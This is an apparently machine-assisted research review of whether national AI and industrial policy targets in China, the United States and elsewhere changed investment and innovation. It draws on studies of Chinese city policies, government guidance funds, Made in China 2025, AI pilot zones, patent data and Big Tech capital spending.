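The State Council sets national aims, and ministries turn them into programmes that firms can apply to. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from May 2015, named ten industries, including robotics, electric cars and next-generation information technology. The industry ministry then ran a fund named after the plan. Branstetter and Li (2022), in *Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?*, report that the ministry's 2016 guidelines called for applicants to provide three years of audited accounts and evidence of their intellectual property.

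Provinces and cities also write their own plans, which are more likely than the central government's to offer money. Fang, Li and Lu (2025), in *Decoding China's Industrial Policies*, used language models to read about 3 million government documents from 2000 to 2022 and classified about 770,000 as industrial policies. Subsidies appear in 48% of the city documents but only 25% of the central ones. The central government relies more on rules about who may enter a market.

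City leaders have a career reason to follow their superiors, because the Communist Party controls promotions at every level. Fang and colleagues find that cities follow their province's choice of industries more closely than Beijing's, which would make sense if mayors care most about the officials directly above them. Cities follow their province more closely if they are poorer or if the province has many cities, where more leaders compete for the same posts. They follow it less closely if their leaders share a hometown, college or former workplace with provincial leaders, perhaps because city leaders with such ties have less need to prove their loyalty.

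Officials who move to a new city also tend to support the industries they supported in the last one. A city might therefore start to subsidise robotics because its new mayor did so elsewhere, even if its documents cite a national plan.

Much of the money now goes through government guidance funds, state-backed funds that buy shares in companies in favoured sectors. The funds get their capital from taxes, land sales, state-owned companies and state banks. Many must invest locally. A provincial fund might put 100 million yuan into a city fund, which puts 60 million into a venture capital fund, which buys a tenth of a robotics start-up. Adding up the sizes of all three funds would count some of the money more than once.

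To avoid this problem, Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, traced investments through up to four layers of funds until they reached a company that made something. They found that 73% of the money had passed through at least one intermediate fund.

### Greater compliance since 2013

*Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2025) used 3.7 million policy documents and government work reports to trace the origins of 115,679 policies. Of the policies that Chinese cities carried out between 2004 and 2020, 82% began as local initiatives. About three-quarters of these spread from one local government to another without any action by the central government.

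Cities followed the central government more closely after Xi Jinping took power in late 2012. Policies that the central government had started or promoted made up about 30% of an average city's policies before 2013, and the share then rose to 42%. A new central policy used to spread to about ten cities within three years, and later spread to nearly three times as many. The similarity between local and central documents also roughly doubled, even when Luo and colleagues left out slogans and compared only the substance.

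Changes in how city leaders were promoted help to explain the shift. Before 2013, leaders who scored one standard deviation higher on an index of policy innovation were about 8% more likely to be promoted, while compliance (adopting central policies promptly) made no measurable difference. After 2013, innovation no longer improved their chances, and leaders who scored one standard deviation higher on compliance were about 8% more likely to be promoted. These figures control for local economic growth, which also helps officials' careers.

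Fang and colleagues see the same turning point in the industries that cities chose to support. The cities' choices had little connection to Beijing's before 2013 and a clear one afterwards. Fang and colleagues also find that central policies became broader and stronger around that time.

The State Council published its AI plan four years into this period, when local officials had good reason to respond. The plan probably led some cities to write AI plans they would not otherwise have written. But compliance had begun to rise across many policy areas before the AI plan existed. A study that credited the plan with all the local activity that followed would also be counting the effect of Xi's wider centralisation.

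A city can also copy a plan without funding it. Fang and colleagues checked for this by matching the policy documents to tax records for more than a million firms. When a city supported an industry, subsidies to firms in that industry were on average 6% higher. Among firms that already existed, the increase was only 1.8%. Much of the difference therefore seems to come from changes in which firms were in the industry, such as the entry of new firms that received larger subsidies.

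The support reached companies, but the documents may not have caused all of it. More firms were already entering an industry in the year before a city announced its support. Those firms may have heard that the policy was coming, or officials may have picked industries that were already growing. Fang and colleagues describe their findings as "only descriptive" for this reason.

### Imitation and overcapacity

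When many cities follow the same central target, total investment can rise while each project becomes less useful. For example, if ten cities each build an AI computing centre but there are customers for only five, all ten still count as investment.

Fang and colleagues find signs of this waste. They ranked cities by how early they began to support an industry. In the cities that moved first, support was associated with new firms and more capital, but the cities that copied them attracted less capital. Firms in the later cities also gained less revenue and profit, and some did worse than before. Overcapacity may explain this, or the later cities may have made poorer choices, since they relied more on simple tools such as subsidies and cheap land and less often picked industries in which they had an advantage.

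Luo and colleagues measured how well an industry suited a city by where businesses had invested before the policy began. If robotics had attracted 4% of past investment in a city but 2% in the rest of the country, the city's score for robotics would be 2. If robotics had attracted only 1% in that city, the score would be 0.5, a sign that investors saw better opportunities elsewhere. A second measure used the presence of local suppliers instead.

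By these measures, the industries that cities promoted at Beijing's urging suited those cities 18% to 22% less well than the industries they chose themselves. The gap was the same when Luo and colleagues looked only at policies that offered subsidies, so cities were not just repeating Beijing's language with no intention of acting on it.

Policies had smaller effects where the match was poor. Where the match score based on past investment was one standard deviation higher, a policy led to about 29% more industrial output and 19% more patents. For the score based on suppliers, the differences were smaller, at 8% for output and 9% for patents.

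From these estimates, Luo and colleagues calculate that centralisation since 2013 has cost China about 580 billion yuan a year in industrial output. They set this against a gain of about 121 billion yuan, because centralisation made officials less reluctant to copy good ideas from their rivals for promotion. Both figures depend on a long chain of estimates and leave out benefits that Beijing may value more than output. Luo and colleagues find that the central government was more likely than local governments to promote industries important to national security, and it might accept lower returns there.

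Spending is therefore a poor measure of what an AI target achieved. A rival government that counted China's new AI parks and funds could overestimate how quickly the country's technology was improving.

### Firms linked to Made in China 2025

Made in China 2025 was a manufacturing plan, but it offers the closest thing to a test of what happens to firms under a Chinese target with a deadline. The government never published a list of the firms it had chosen, so Branstetter and Li searched the annual reports of listed companies for the plan's name. They compared 718 manufacturers that mentioned it between 2015 and 2018 with 939 that did not, using difference-in-differences on data from 2011 to 2018.

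| Outcome | Estimated change at firms that mentioned the plan | Statistically clear? |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation subsidies | About 20% more | Yes |
| All subsidies | About 10% less | No |
| Research spending as a share of sales | 0.45 percentage points more | Yes |
| Chinese invention patents | Slightly more | No |
| US patents | Slightly more | No |
| Sales per worker | About 3% less | No |
| Total factor productivity | About 1% more | No |

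Total factor productivity is how much a firm produces from a given amount of labour, capital and materials. The average firm spent 3.9% of its sales on research, so an extra 0.45 percentage points is an increase of about 12%. The effect grew from 0.2 points in the year a firm first mentioned the plan to about 0.7 points two and three years later. Branstetter and Li found similar results when they extended the data beyond 2018.

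On this evidence, the plan seems to have moved some money towards research. The result for subsidies is less certain, because the rise in innovation subsidies was no longer statistically clear when Branstetter and Li instead counted every firm in the ten chosen industries as targeted.

Stanford University's centre on the Chinese economy, SCCEI, summarises the published version of the study in *Has "Made in China 2025" Caused China's Manufacturing Firms to Be More Productive?* The summary suggests that the plan reallocated subsidies without increasing them, because innovation subsidies rose and total subsidies did not. This may be right, but the estimates are too imprecise to confirm it. A typical firm in the sample received about 0.9 million yuan a year in innovation subsidies and 6.7 million in all subsidies, so a 20% rise in innovation subsidies would raise the total by only about 3%. The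 margin of error for total subsidies runs from a fall of 23% to a rise of 6%, so the study could easily have missed a 3% increase.

Firms may also have relabelled subsidies or spending. Branstetter and Li had to sort subsidies by the reasons that firms gave for them, and firms could have described ordinary engineering costs as research if that helped them qualify.

SCCEI notes that the chosen firms were also larger, received more subsidies and did more research before the plan began. A steady gap would not distort the comparison, but the chosen firms' patenting was already rising faster, and the ministry used patents to select firms. In 2015, a firm with twice as many patents as another was about 3 percentage points more likely to mention the plan. Any later gap in patents is therefore hard to attribute to the plan.

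The lack of a clear productivity gain also does not prove that the plan failed. Most of the data cover four years or less after a firm first mentioned the plan, and new research can take longer to affect production. The results for total factor productivity are consistent with anything from a loss of about 2% to a gain of about 5%.

Branstetter and Li's small average effect could also reflect real gains in some industries and wasted money in others. Cheng, Xu and Yang (2026), in *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China*, cite 2025 research by Hua and co-authors, who found that industries in which China had a stronger comparative advantage produced more innovation after its industrial policies. This fits with Luo and colleagues' finding that policies work better where conditions suit them.

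Made in China 2025 had a more visible effect abroad. Early versions of the plan included targets for Chinese firms' share of domestic and foreign markets, and the Trump administration cited it in 2018 to help justify tariffs on China. The Chinese government then played it down. The industry ministry's 2017 funding guidelines had the plan's name in their title, but the 2018 guidelines for the same fund left it out. The government apparently thought the name had become a liability but the spending was still worthwhile. This is some of the best evidence that a target can provoke a rival, although Washington had many other complaints about Chinese trade.

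### State funds and private investors in AI

Beraja and colleagues counted 1,863 government guidance funds with total capital of $912 billion by mid-2023. Between 2000 and 2023, the funds invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI firms. Cheng and colleagues give a fundraising goal of $1.52 trillion for about the same number of funds, so the state appears to have raised about 60% of its goal.

The state funds favoured AI only slightly more than private investors did. AI firms received 23% of the money that government funds invested in companies, and 21% of the money from private venture funds. If the national target had pushed state funds towards AI against private investors' judgment, we would expect a larger gap. The target could still have increased AI investment by encouraging both kinds of investor.

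These shares also depend on a broad definition of AI. Beraja and colleagues identified AI firms by searching official business descriptions for terms such as "big data", "robotics" and "automation". This gave them 1.4 million firms, most of which never received venture capital.

The timing suggests that the AI plan did not prompt the creation of the funds. Government investment in AI firms had been growing steadily since 2015, two years before the plan. Officials created an average of 238 local funds a year from 2013 to 2018 but only 115 a year after that, so the pace slowed soon after Beijing announced its AI target. A weaker economy and stricter rules explain much of the slowdown.

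Cheng and colleagues trace the growth of state funds to an unrelated reform, the 2014 amendment of China's Budget Law, which made it harder for local governments to borrow off the books and hand out subsidies. Officials still needed economic growth to win promotion, so they looked for another way to support industry. In 2015, Wuhan's government said that money for industrial development should go into equity investments instead of subsidies. Cities that had relied most on subsidies before the reform increased their government venture investment the most afterwards.

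### Whether private money follows a signal

Of the 4,115 AI firms that received both government and private venture capital, about 71% received the government money first. State investment may have acted as a signal that persuaded private investors to join, or the state may have picked good firms that private investors would have found anyway.

Two of Beraja and colleagues' results support the idea that private investors treated government investment as a signal. Private investors were more likely to follow when a government fund had chosen the firm directly than when the money had come through another fund. This suggests that they were responding to the choice and not just the money. The pattern was also stronger for firms that had produced little software, about which investors had less evidence of their own. Investors might have taken state investment as a sign that a firm was likely to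 get permits or public contracts.

But officials may also choose direct investments more carefully, or make them in firms that are already close to winning a contract. Private investors could then be responding to the contract. Location is another possible explanation, because private funds cluster in rich coastal cities while government funds are spread more evenly across the country. In a poorer province, the state may invest first because there are no other investors.

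The 71% figure also leaves out firms that never attracted private venture capital. Government funds invested in 9,623 AI firms, and private investors later invested in roughly 2,900 of them, or about 30%. More than half had received no private venture capital by the end of the data, although some may have raised it since.

The firms' later performance can also be interpreted in different ways. Firms with government money increased their software output by about 500% by 2023, growing faster than firms with private money. However, they started from a much lower base, since privately backed firms had produced about three times as much software when they received their investment. For example, a firm that goes from 2 programs to 12 has grown by 500%, while one that goes from 6 to 30 has grown by 400% but added more than twice as many programs. Privately backed firms still produced more in total.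 Beraja and colleagues say they cannot determine how government funds identify promising firms.

The Budget Law reform allows a better test because it pushed some cities towards government venture capital more than others, for reasons largely unrelated to any particular firm. Cheng and colleagues find that private venture investment rose more in the cities the reform affected most. At the early stage, when investors know least about a firm, private investment rose mainly where the government was willing to invest alongside private funds. This supports the idea that state investment reassures private investors.

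Even this test covers all industries, not just AI, and it measures the effect of replacing subsidies with equity. Some private investors may have responded to the loss of subsidies, which had helped weak firms compete. In the same test, fewer new firms appeared in the most affected cities, but those that did were larger, and the cities produced more patents.

Private investors may follow government money because they take it as a signal of quality, or because the government picks firms that would have attracted them anyway. To tell which, researchers would need to compare AI firms that narrowly won government investment with firms that narrowly missed it. If private money then went mainly to the winners, the government's decision would probably be the reason. That would still show only the effect of a state investment, not of a national AI target, which is less directly connected to private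 investment. SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* also says it is unclear whether the innovation these funds have produced justifies their cost.

### AI pilot zones

In a programme more directly tied to the AI plan, the Ministry of Science and Technology named 17 cities and one county as AI pilot zones from 2019 to 2021, beginning with Beijing. The zones were meant to test AI applications, policies and ways of supporting research. Because the ministry chose them in stages, many researchers have treated the rollout as a natural experiment, comparing the zones with other cities before and after selection.

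To choose the pilot zones, the ministry asked applicants to show that they had strong AI research, an industrial base, good infrastructure and supportive policies. Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hangzhou already had many of the country's leading technology companies. When large language models took off at the end of 2022, these cities would have attracted far more AI investment than an ordinary provincial city even without the pilot zones.

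A comparison with cities that joined later would be fairer, but the ministry had said it wanted about 20 zones, so some of those cities could already have increased their AI spending to improve their chances of selection. A standard analysis would miss that part of the programme's effect.

Several AI zones were also part of other programmes. Shanghai, Chongqing and Shenyang, for example, already belonged to national pilot zones for big data. With only 18 AI zones, researchers have few ways to separate the effect of AI-zone status from the effects of other programmes.

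Researchers have credited the AI zones with changes in many outcomes, including patents, productivity, jobs and carbon emissions. Some of these changes could have caused others, since more investment in AI could lead to more patents. But the results come from the same few cities, so they do not independently confirm one another. If researchers tested 20 unrelated outcomes that the zones did not affect, using the usual 5% significance level, they would have a 64% chance of finding at least one false effect. Journals are also more likely to publish positive results.

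Studies of investment would be more persuasive if they compared firms that narrowly qualified for the programme with firms that narrowly missed out, such as AI companies of similar size in a chosen city and in a close runner-up. They would also have to show that total investment rose, because a company that moves its laboratory from a neighbouring city into a zone makes the zone look successful without adding to the country's AI effort.

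### From subsidies to mandates

The government's methods have changed since most of these data were collected. In *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, a report for the research institute RAND, DiPippo, Sine and Lenain (2026) describe a shift from direct spending towards mandates, which are instructions to companies, banks and local governments to support the state's priorities. Local budgets tightened after about 2021. Direct subsidies, tax breaks and government purchasing peaked around 2022 and have since levelled off or fallen.

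Beijing may still care as much about its targets even though subsidies are lower. If officials tell a state bank to lend more to AI companies, or a state-owned manufacturer to buy Chinese AI software, the bank or manufacturer bears the cost, which may never appear in a public budget. DiPippo and colleagues say that these costs are hard to measure, and that it is unclear whether the new approach is more efficient or just creates unfunded obligations.

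Mandates also make it harder to judge whether a policy caused additional investment. A manufacturer that buys AI software under instruction may have wanted it anyway, but has good reason to tell officials that it was following their guidance. DiPippo and colleagues argue that firms now gain access to resources by signalling their alignment with strategic sectors, sometimes at the expense of commercial performance. If so, identifying targeted firms by the slogans in their annual reports, as Branstetter and Li did for Made in China 2025, will become less reliable.

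The Chinese state mostly leaves AI development to private firms and steers them through tax incentives, official titles such as "Little Giant" for promising smaller companies, Communist Party oversight, and small state shareholdings known as golden shares. State-owned companies have a larger role in heavy industry and sectors the government considers sensitive for security.

Guidance funds remain important, but DiPippo and colleagues describe serious weaknesses in local funds, including corruption, pressure for quick results and rules that keep money in the local area. They doubt that tighter supervision alone will solve these problems, because short lifespans and political control over investments are part of how the funds work.

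The central government has also set up larger funds. A national AI fund was registered in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) of committed capital. That March, the head of China's planning agency announced a national venture fund for AI and other new technologies, meant to attract nearly 1 trillion yuan over 20 years. The long lifespan should reduce the pressure for quick results. But the 1 trillion yuan is a goal, and much of it has to come from private investors and from local governments, which are short of money.

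## Cross-country studies: what AI policies and rivals' plans changed

Every Chinese city works under the same national plans, so comparing cities can't show what would happen in a country without such plans, or how companies abroad react. International data can help with both. In *Innovation Policies and Inventors’ Productivity*, Liu, Moshirian and colleagues followed AI inventors in 42 countries as their governments adopted AI policies. In *How Do U.S. Firms Withstand Foreign Industrial Policies?*, Cen, Fos and Jiang (2024) followed American factories after China's government singled out the same industries for support.

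Inventors filed slightly more unusual AI patents once their country had an AI policy, but fewer AI patents overall, though the fall may have had little to do with the policy. American factories shrank after a Chinese plan favoured their industry, whereas we would expect them to grow in a race.

### Choosing a start date

Liu and colleagues began with the OECD's database of more than 1,000 policies from 69 countries. They had a language model, GPT-4o, read each description ten times, and kept a policy if at least seven of the ten answers classed it as national and related to AI. They report keeping 120 policies in one passage and 188 in another.

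A before-and-after comparison needs one start date for each country. Liu and colleagues used the year of a country's first AI policy and counted every later year as covered, because governments usually kept adding policies. This is reasonable for studying sustained support but works badly for studying leadership targets, because the first policy was often much narrower than a leadership target. The last two columns of this table give the estimated changes after the start date.

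| Country | Start date in the study | Leadership target | AI patents per inventor | Novel share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2011, National Robotics Initiative | 2019 | −10% | +2.3 points |
| United Kingdom | 2015, Alan Turing Institute | 2021 | −14% | No clear change |
| China | 2016, "Internet+" AI plan | 2017 | +13% | No clear change |
| South Korea | 2017, AI Innovation Hub | 2019 | −6% | +2.2 points |

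The patent data stop in 2019, the year of Trump's first order on AI leadership and before Britain's strategy. Liu and colleagues date Germany's AI policy from a strategy for automated driving and Australia's from a medical research fund. The UAE announced a target in 2017, but they count no AI inventors there. Their results therefore describe what followed the start of government interest in AI, and provide little evidence about what happens when a government promises to lead.

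Liu and colleagues are also unreliable on recent American policy. In their introduction, they write that the AI Action Plan of 2025 involves billions of dollars of public investment in firms like OpenAI and Nvidia. This appears to be wrong, and in a footnote they instead describe the plan as deregulation and faster construction of data centres. They also list Stargate as a government initiative, although it is a data-centre venture of OpenAI and other companies. Neither point affects the estimates, which use much older data.

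### More novelty, fewer patents

Liu and colleagues identified about 1.57 million AI patent applications from 2006 to 2019. They compared each inventor's record before and after the inventor's country adopted its first AI policy, then subtracted the change among inventors in countries that had not yet adopted one. Following the same people removes the effect of fixed differences between them, such as talent.

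The study counts a patent as novel if nobody filed a closely similar one in the same year. After the first policy, the novel share of an inventor's AI patents rose by 2.8 percentage points, from an average of about 26%. The number of novel patents rose by about 3%, while the total fell by 9%.

Suppose a group of inventors would have filed 1,000 AI patents without a policy, 245 of them novel. On these estimates, they would file about 910 with a policy, about 253 of them novel. That is about eight more novel patents and roughly 100 fewer ordinary ones.

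Patents also received about 30% fewer citations each, though this estimate is less certain. All these falls are relative. Inventors filed more patents over time in both groups of countries, but the increase was smaller where a policy was in force.

Liu and colleagues explain the pattern as a J-curve, in which output dips while people try something difficult and recovers once they find what works. On this view, governments paid inventors to take risks that companies would have avoided. Novel patents did tend to take longer to develop. They were slightly more likely to receive no citations, but about twice as likely to be among the most-cited 0.1%.

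This explains a fall in the number of patents better than a fall in citations. Novel patents received more citations on average than other patents, so a shift towards them should have raised average citations. The explanation can be right only if the extra novel patents that policies encouraged were much worse than the usual ones, or if something else reduced citations.

The explanation also fits some countries much better than others. Liu and colleagues report separate results for 25 countries. Patents per inventor clearly fell in 16 of them, but the novel share clearly rose in only four: the United States, Japan, South Korea and Russia. In Britain, Germany and France, inventors filed fewer patents without any clear gain in novelty.

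The recovery is similarly uncertain. Liu and colleagues see one from about the third year, and by the eighth year inventors in countries with a policy were filing more of the most-cited 1% of patents than the comparison group, though fewer patents overall. But of the 25 countries, only the United States, whose policy began in 2011, has an eighth year in these data. The long-run gain could therefore reflect the rise of deep learning in the United States after 2012 rather than its policy. When Liu and colleagues add up patents by country instead of following inventors, there is no recovery by the third year. The shortfall was about 28% in the second year and 30% from the third year on.

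### The same fall in patents unrelated to AI

If AI policies caused the fall, patents in other fields should have changed much less. Liu and colleagues ran this check, but their table of results contradicts their claim that the changes outside AI were much smaller.

| Change after a country's first AI policy | AI patents | Other patents |
|---|---|---|
| Patents per inventor | −9% | −9% |
| Citation-weighted patents | −38% | −33% |
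| Citations per patent | −30% | −36% |

The estimates for non-AI patents are imprecise. They are consistent with no change, which is why Liu and colleagues treat the check as a success, but they are just as consistent with a fall as large as the one in AI patents. Liu and colleagues suggest that weaker AI research could have held back other fields, but it is hard to see how that would cause an equally large fall across all other technology. A simpler explanation is that inventors in the countries that adopted AI policies were losing ground generally, perhaps because many of those countries were rich and growing slowly.

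Two other checks also weakened the finding. When Liu and colleagues allowed for income per person, the fall in patents shrank from 9% to 6%, and the fall in citation-weighted patents from 38% to 18%. When they used a different method for handling the staggered start dates, the fall in the number of patents disappeared, although citations still fell.

The fall in AI patents remains when the researchers leave out the United States, China or both, so the two largest powers are not driving it. They also considered whether inventors had started to keep their work secret. This should be clearest in military patents, which did not change much. But a company that hides a training method from its competitors has different motives from an army, so the check doesn't rule out secrecy in commercial AI.

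The rise in novelty is more robust because it appears under several definitions of a novel patent. But it becomes small and statistically weak under the alternative method for staggered dates. The study supports at most a modest change in what inventors work on.

### Strategies, money and rules

Liu and colleagues also estimated the effect of each type of policy separately, which comes closer to separating the effect of announcements from the effect of funding. Their "governance" category covers strategic direction and oversight. An earlier version of the paper, *Innovation Policy and Inventors’ Productivity*, lists national AI strategies in this category, along with coordinating bodies, public consultations and the use of AI in government.

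| Type of policy | Novel share | AI patents per inventor |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, including national strategies | No clear change | No clear change |
| Financial support | +2.4 points | −9% |
| Computing, skills and collaboration | +3.6 points | −14% |
| Guidance and regulation | −2.3 points | −8% |

On this evidence, strategies alone changed little, while money and computing facilities were associated with a shift towards novel work. This is consistent with inventors responding more to resources than to declarations. But the comparison is rough, because governments often fund research when they publish a strategy, and Liu and colleagues estimated the effect of each type of policy without holding the others constant. The governance category also includes consultations, so averaging could hide a strong effect of ambitious strategies.

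Guidance and regulation were associated with less novelty and fewer patents. Liu and colleagues suspect that standard rules, even ones meant to promote trustworthy AI, restrict researchers' freedom to explore, and they connect this to American deregulation. The result is weak evidence for deregulation, because most of these policies were European and the estimate therefore also includes anything else that affected European inventors. Liu and colleagues call for more research. Patents also don't measure whether the rules achieved their aims, such as preventing harm.

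Their figures for each government's support are doubtful too. They put Britain's average AI budget at about $4.2 billion a year, two and a half times the American figure. For the United States they used NITRD's totals, which begin with the 2020 budget, later than almost all the patents in the study. Their finding that larger budgets were associated with more novelty is therefore hard to trust.

American patents provide more direct evidence about government funding, because inventors must disclose it. Funded AI patents were 17.6 percentage points more likely to be novel than unfunded ones in the same field and year. They were more likely to be cited at least once, but only about half as likely to be among the most-cited 1%. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the government backs work that companies would not. The comparison doesn't show whether an AI policy changed the kind of research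 the government funds, because the same agencies may have favoured unusual projects long before 2011.

None of this measures investment. A company can spend billions on data centres without filing a patent, or file more patents from an unchanged research budget. Liu and colleagues' study, which they believe is the first of how AI policies affect AI innovation, does not estimate whether a national strategy raised private spending. Researchers could use the same approach to estimate this if they replaced patents with company investment and used the dates on which governments announced targets. They would then have to decide which country to credit when, say, a Japanese fund buys shares in an American company that builds its data centre in the UAE.

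### American factories and China's Five-Year Plans

China's Five-Year Plans name the industries the government wants to encourage. Cen and colleagues studied the plans of 2001, 2006 and 2011 by linking American census records on about 1.6 million business sites to Chinese surveys of about 1.1 million firms, both covering manufacturing. The Chinese surveys end in 2013, so they studied the 2016 plan only in a separate analysis of job advertisements.

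Cen and colleagues counted an industry as targeted if a plan encouraged it and its subsidies then rose more than the typical industry's. They compared targeted industries with industries the plan did not name. In China, the number of firms rose 14.5% more in targeted industries than in the others, and employment rose 12.5% more.

Over the five years after a plan, American factories in the same industries had 3.6% lower output, 5.1% lower employment and 6.1% lower investment than they would otherwise have had. The chance that a factory would close in a given year rose by one percentage point, from about 8%. The effects were small in the year of the plan and grew over time. By the fourth year after it, employment was nearly 10% lower, and output and investment were 7% to 8% lower.

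Investors reacted sooner. Among listed American companies in targeted industries, the ratio of market value to the book value of assets began to fall in the year of the plan and was about 5% below the average level by the next year. Their shareholders' cumulative returns were by then about 14 percentage points lower than those of other companies' shareholders. Employers began posting fewer job advertisements in the year after a plan.

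Neither share prices nor job advertisements in these American industries had fallen behind before the plans. Cen and colleagues argue that Beijing could hardly have foreseen the industries' decline better than investors and managers did, so the plans probably caused it. This argument makes it less likely that Beijing was simply picking industries in which American firms were about to fail. It is weaker against the possibility that Beijing picked industries in which Chinese firms were about to succeed, because American investors may not have followed those firms closely. An earlier version of the study, *A Race to Lead* (2021), found that Chinese subsidies tended to go to industries already growing in both countries.

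The timing of the first plan is another difficulty, because China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, which made it easier for Chinese factories to sell abroad. The targeted industries may have gained more from this than others. Cen and colleagues still found an effect, though a smaller one, in industries with few Chinese imports, so competition in the American market can't explain everything. But the two countries' firms also compete for customers elsewhere.

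Even if the plans caused the decline, the subsidies may have been responsible rather than the announcement, since targeted industries by definition received a large increase in subsidies. The best evidence that the announcement mattered is that share prices fell in the year of a plan, before Chinese production had much time to grow. But the American share data are annual, so other news that year could also explain the fall. Cen and colleagues had monthly data for China, where share prices in targeted industries began to rise about a month before the plan came out.

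### Moving rather than matching

Many American companies responded by changing what they made. Suppose a company has one factory that makes solar panels and another that makes the machines used to produce them. If a Chinese plan encourages solar panel production, cheaper Chinese panels hurt the first factory, but Chinese panel makers may buy machines from the second. Industries that bought from the targeted sector could also gain, because their supplies became cheaper.

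Cen and colleagues found this kind of shift inside companies. When a company owned a factory in a targeted industry and another in a related industry that traded heavily with China, employment at the related factory rose by 3% to 5% and investment by 5% to 7%. Companies with easy access to finance shifted the most, while those short of money generally changed little.

Other companies moved production to China, where foreign-owned firms could often receive the same government support. The annual reports of companies in targeted industries contained about 5% more sentences on their Chinese operations. Sentence counts are only indirect evidence that production moved, but the share of foreign-owned firms in the targeted Chinese industries also rose.

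Companies that already had operations in China avoided half to two-thirds of the loss in market value, but they cut their American workforce and investment considerably more than other companies in their position. Operations in China therefore protected shareholders while further reducing American production, and some American investment probably strengthened the industry that Beijing wanted to build.

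In *A Race to Lead*, Cen and colleagues found that the creation of new Chinese firms predicted closures and job losses in the same American industry one and two years later. This counts against a simple version of the racing claim, in which investment on one side prompts more on the other. American companies behaved more like the discouraged follower in some formal models, who competes less once the chance of winning falls. However, they were reacting to prices and profits, and had not been asked to defend their country's rank.

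Governments may react differently from companies, and can act because companies have pulled back. In 2022, after years of factory closures, Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which promised $52.7 billion for domestic chipmaking. In April 2024 Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen complained about China's excess industrial capacity. A Chinese plan could therefore lead American companies to invest less at first and the US government to spend more later. The main data in this study end too early to show any later rise in government spending.

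### Why frontier AI may differ

American manufacturers often lost to Chinese factories that could make similar products more cheaply. The leading AI companies instead compete largely on what their models can do, and each has close American rivals. If one cut its investment because of a Chinese plan, its customers could move to another American company within weeks. OpenAI responded to DeepSeek's R1 by promising earlier releases.

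An American laboratory would also find it harder to escape by moving its most advanced work to China, because American export controls restrict the chips it would need there. Cen and colleagues also describe companies that adapted without help from their own government, whereas Washington now treats leadership in AI as a national goal and has loosened rules, citing that goal.

Their findings may apply better to other parts of the AI industry. Robots, sensors and batteries are manufactured goods, and a Chinese plan that fills the market with cheap robots could drive American robot makers out of business or into related products. Nvidia resembles the machine maker in the solar example, since more AI development in China means more demand for its chips. Its gain depends on what the US government lets it sell and how quickly Chinese chipmakers replace it as a supplier.

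## Company investment: whether AI spending follows national targets

Four American companies, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, account for much of the world's spending on AI. Their spending was already growing rapidly before President Trump promised AI dominance in January 2025, and it grew at about the same rate that year. Many of the investments that the White House attributes to Trump also began before he took office. Government decisions on power, land, tariffs and tax have probably affected where and when companies build, but companies would have responded to those decisions even if nobody had announced a target.

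### Four companies' capital spending

Capital spending is what a company pays for things it will use for years, such as buildings and servers. This table adds up all capital spending by the four companies, including Amazon's spending on warehouses. The figures up to 2025 are rounded totals from company results, and those for 2026 are plans collected in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Totals vary slightly depending on how analysts treat leased equipment.

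| Year | Capital spending | Change from the year before | American target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About $150 billion | | |
| 2023 | About $150 billion | Almost none | |
| 2024 | About $250 billion | $100 billion more (about 65%) | |
| 2025 | About $410 billion | $160 billion more (about 65%) | Order in January, action plan in July |
| 2026 (planned) | $720–740 billion | About $320 billion more (almost 80%) | Restated in June |

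The boom in company AI spending began in 2024, before Trump returned to office, and spending grew no faster in percentage terms in 2025. The annual increase rose from $100 billion to $160 billion, but spending that grows at a steady percentage rate rises by more dollars each year.

Companies had also made large plans before the order. On 3 January 2025, Microsoft said it expected to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its financial year to June. By early February, the four companies' plans for 2025 came to about $320 billion. They spent about $90 billion more than planned, and some of that increase could in principle have been a response to Trump's policies.

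Alphabet raised its planned investment for 2025 from $75 billion to $85 billion on 23 July, the day the White House published its action plan. But Alphabet was reporting its quarterly results that day, as it does every July, and it attributed the increase to demand for its cloud services, which rent computing power to other businesses.

The companies often raise their spending plans during a year, with or without a new national target. Meta spent more in 2024 than it had first forecast. In 2026, by Fitzgerald's count, the four companies' combined plans rose from at least $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $745 billion in July, though the White House had only repeated an existing aim.

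The faster growth planned for 2026 might be a delayed effect of the targets, since a data centre can take more than a year to open after a company decides to build it. Rising sales are a simpler explanation. The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) reports that in the quarter to September, sales at Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, were 48% higher than a year earlier, and Google's cloud sales more than doubled.

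Amazon gave investors a similar reason that October. Its executives said that businesses wanted to run both AI and ordinary software on its cloud service. The executives thought the service could grow by more than 40% in each of the next two years, and they expected Amazon to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. Google had promised to buy $924 billion of equipment, energy and other supplies in future years. Commitments that large make it harder for Google to change its spending quickly in response to a new government policy.

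Supply also limits how much companies can spend and when. Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering computing capacity. Nvidia began shipping its Blackwell chips in large numbers around the start of 2025, so some purchases that followed Trump's order would have been impossible a year before.

The companies have reasons to present their decisions selectively. ENR, a construction trade magazine, reported that the heads of OpenAI and the Japanese investor SoftBank, speaking at the White House in January 2025, credited the Trump administration with helping their data-centre plans. Executives who need permits and export licences benefit from praising the president. Their statements to investors are somewhat more reliable, because shareholders can sue over misleading claims, but shareholders also most want to hear that demand is growing.

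Demand doesn't fully explain the spending either. Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more cash than their businesses brought in during the third quarter of 2026. Google's parent, Alphabet, lost nearly $500 billion in market value in a day after it kept its spending plan that October. The companies are spending well ahead of their profits, probably in part because none wants to lose customers to the others. Government talk of a race could add to that fear, but the companies were already competing for the same customers.

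### Stargate before and after the White House event

Stargate is the best-known investment linked to the American target. On 21 January 2025, two days before signing the order on AI dominance, Trump stood beside the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and the software company Oracle as they announced the joint venture, which would build AI data centres in the United States. They promised $100 billion immediately and up to $500 billion over four years. Trump called it "a new American company", according to Just Security, and said it would create more than 100,000 jobs almost at once. He also named China as a competitor.

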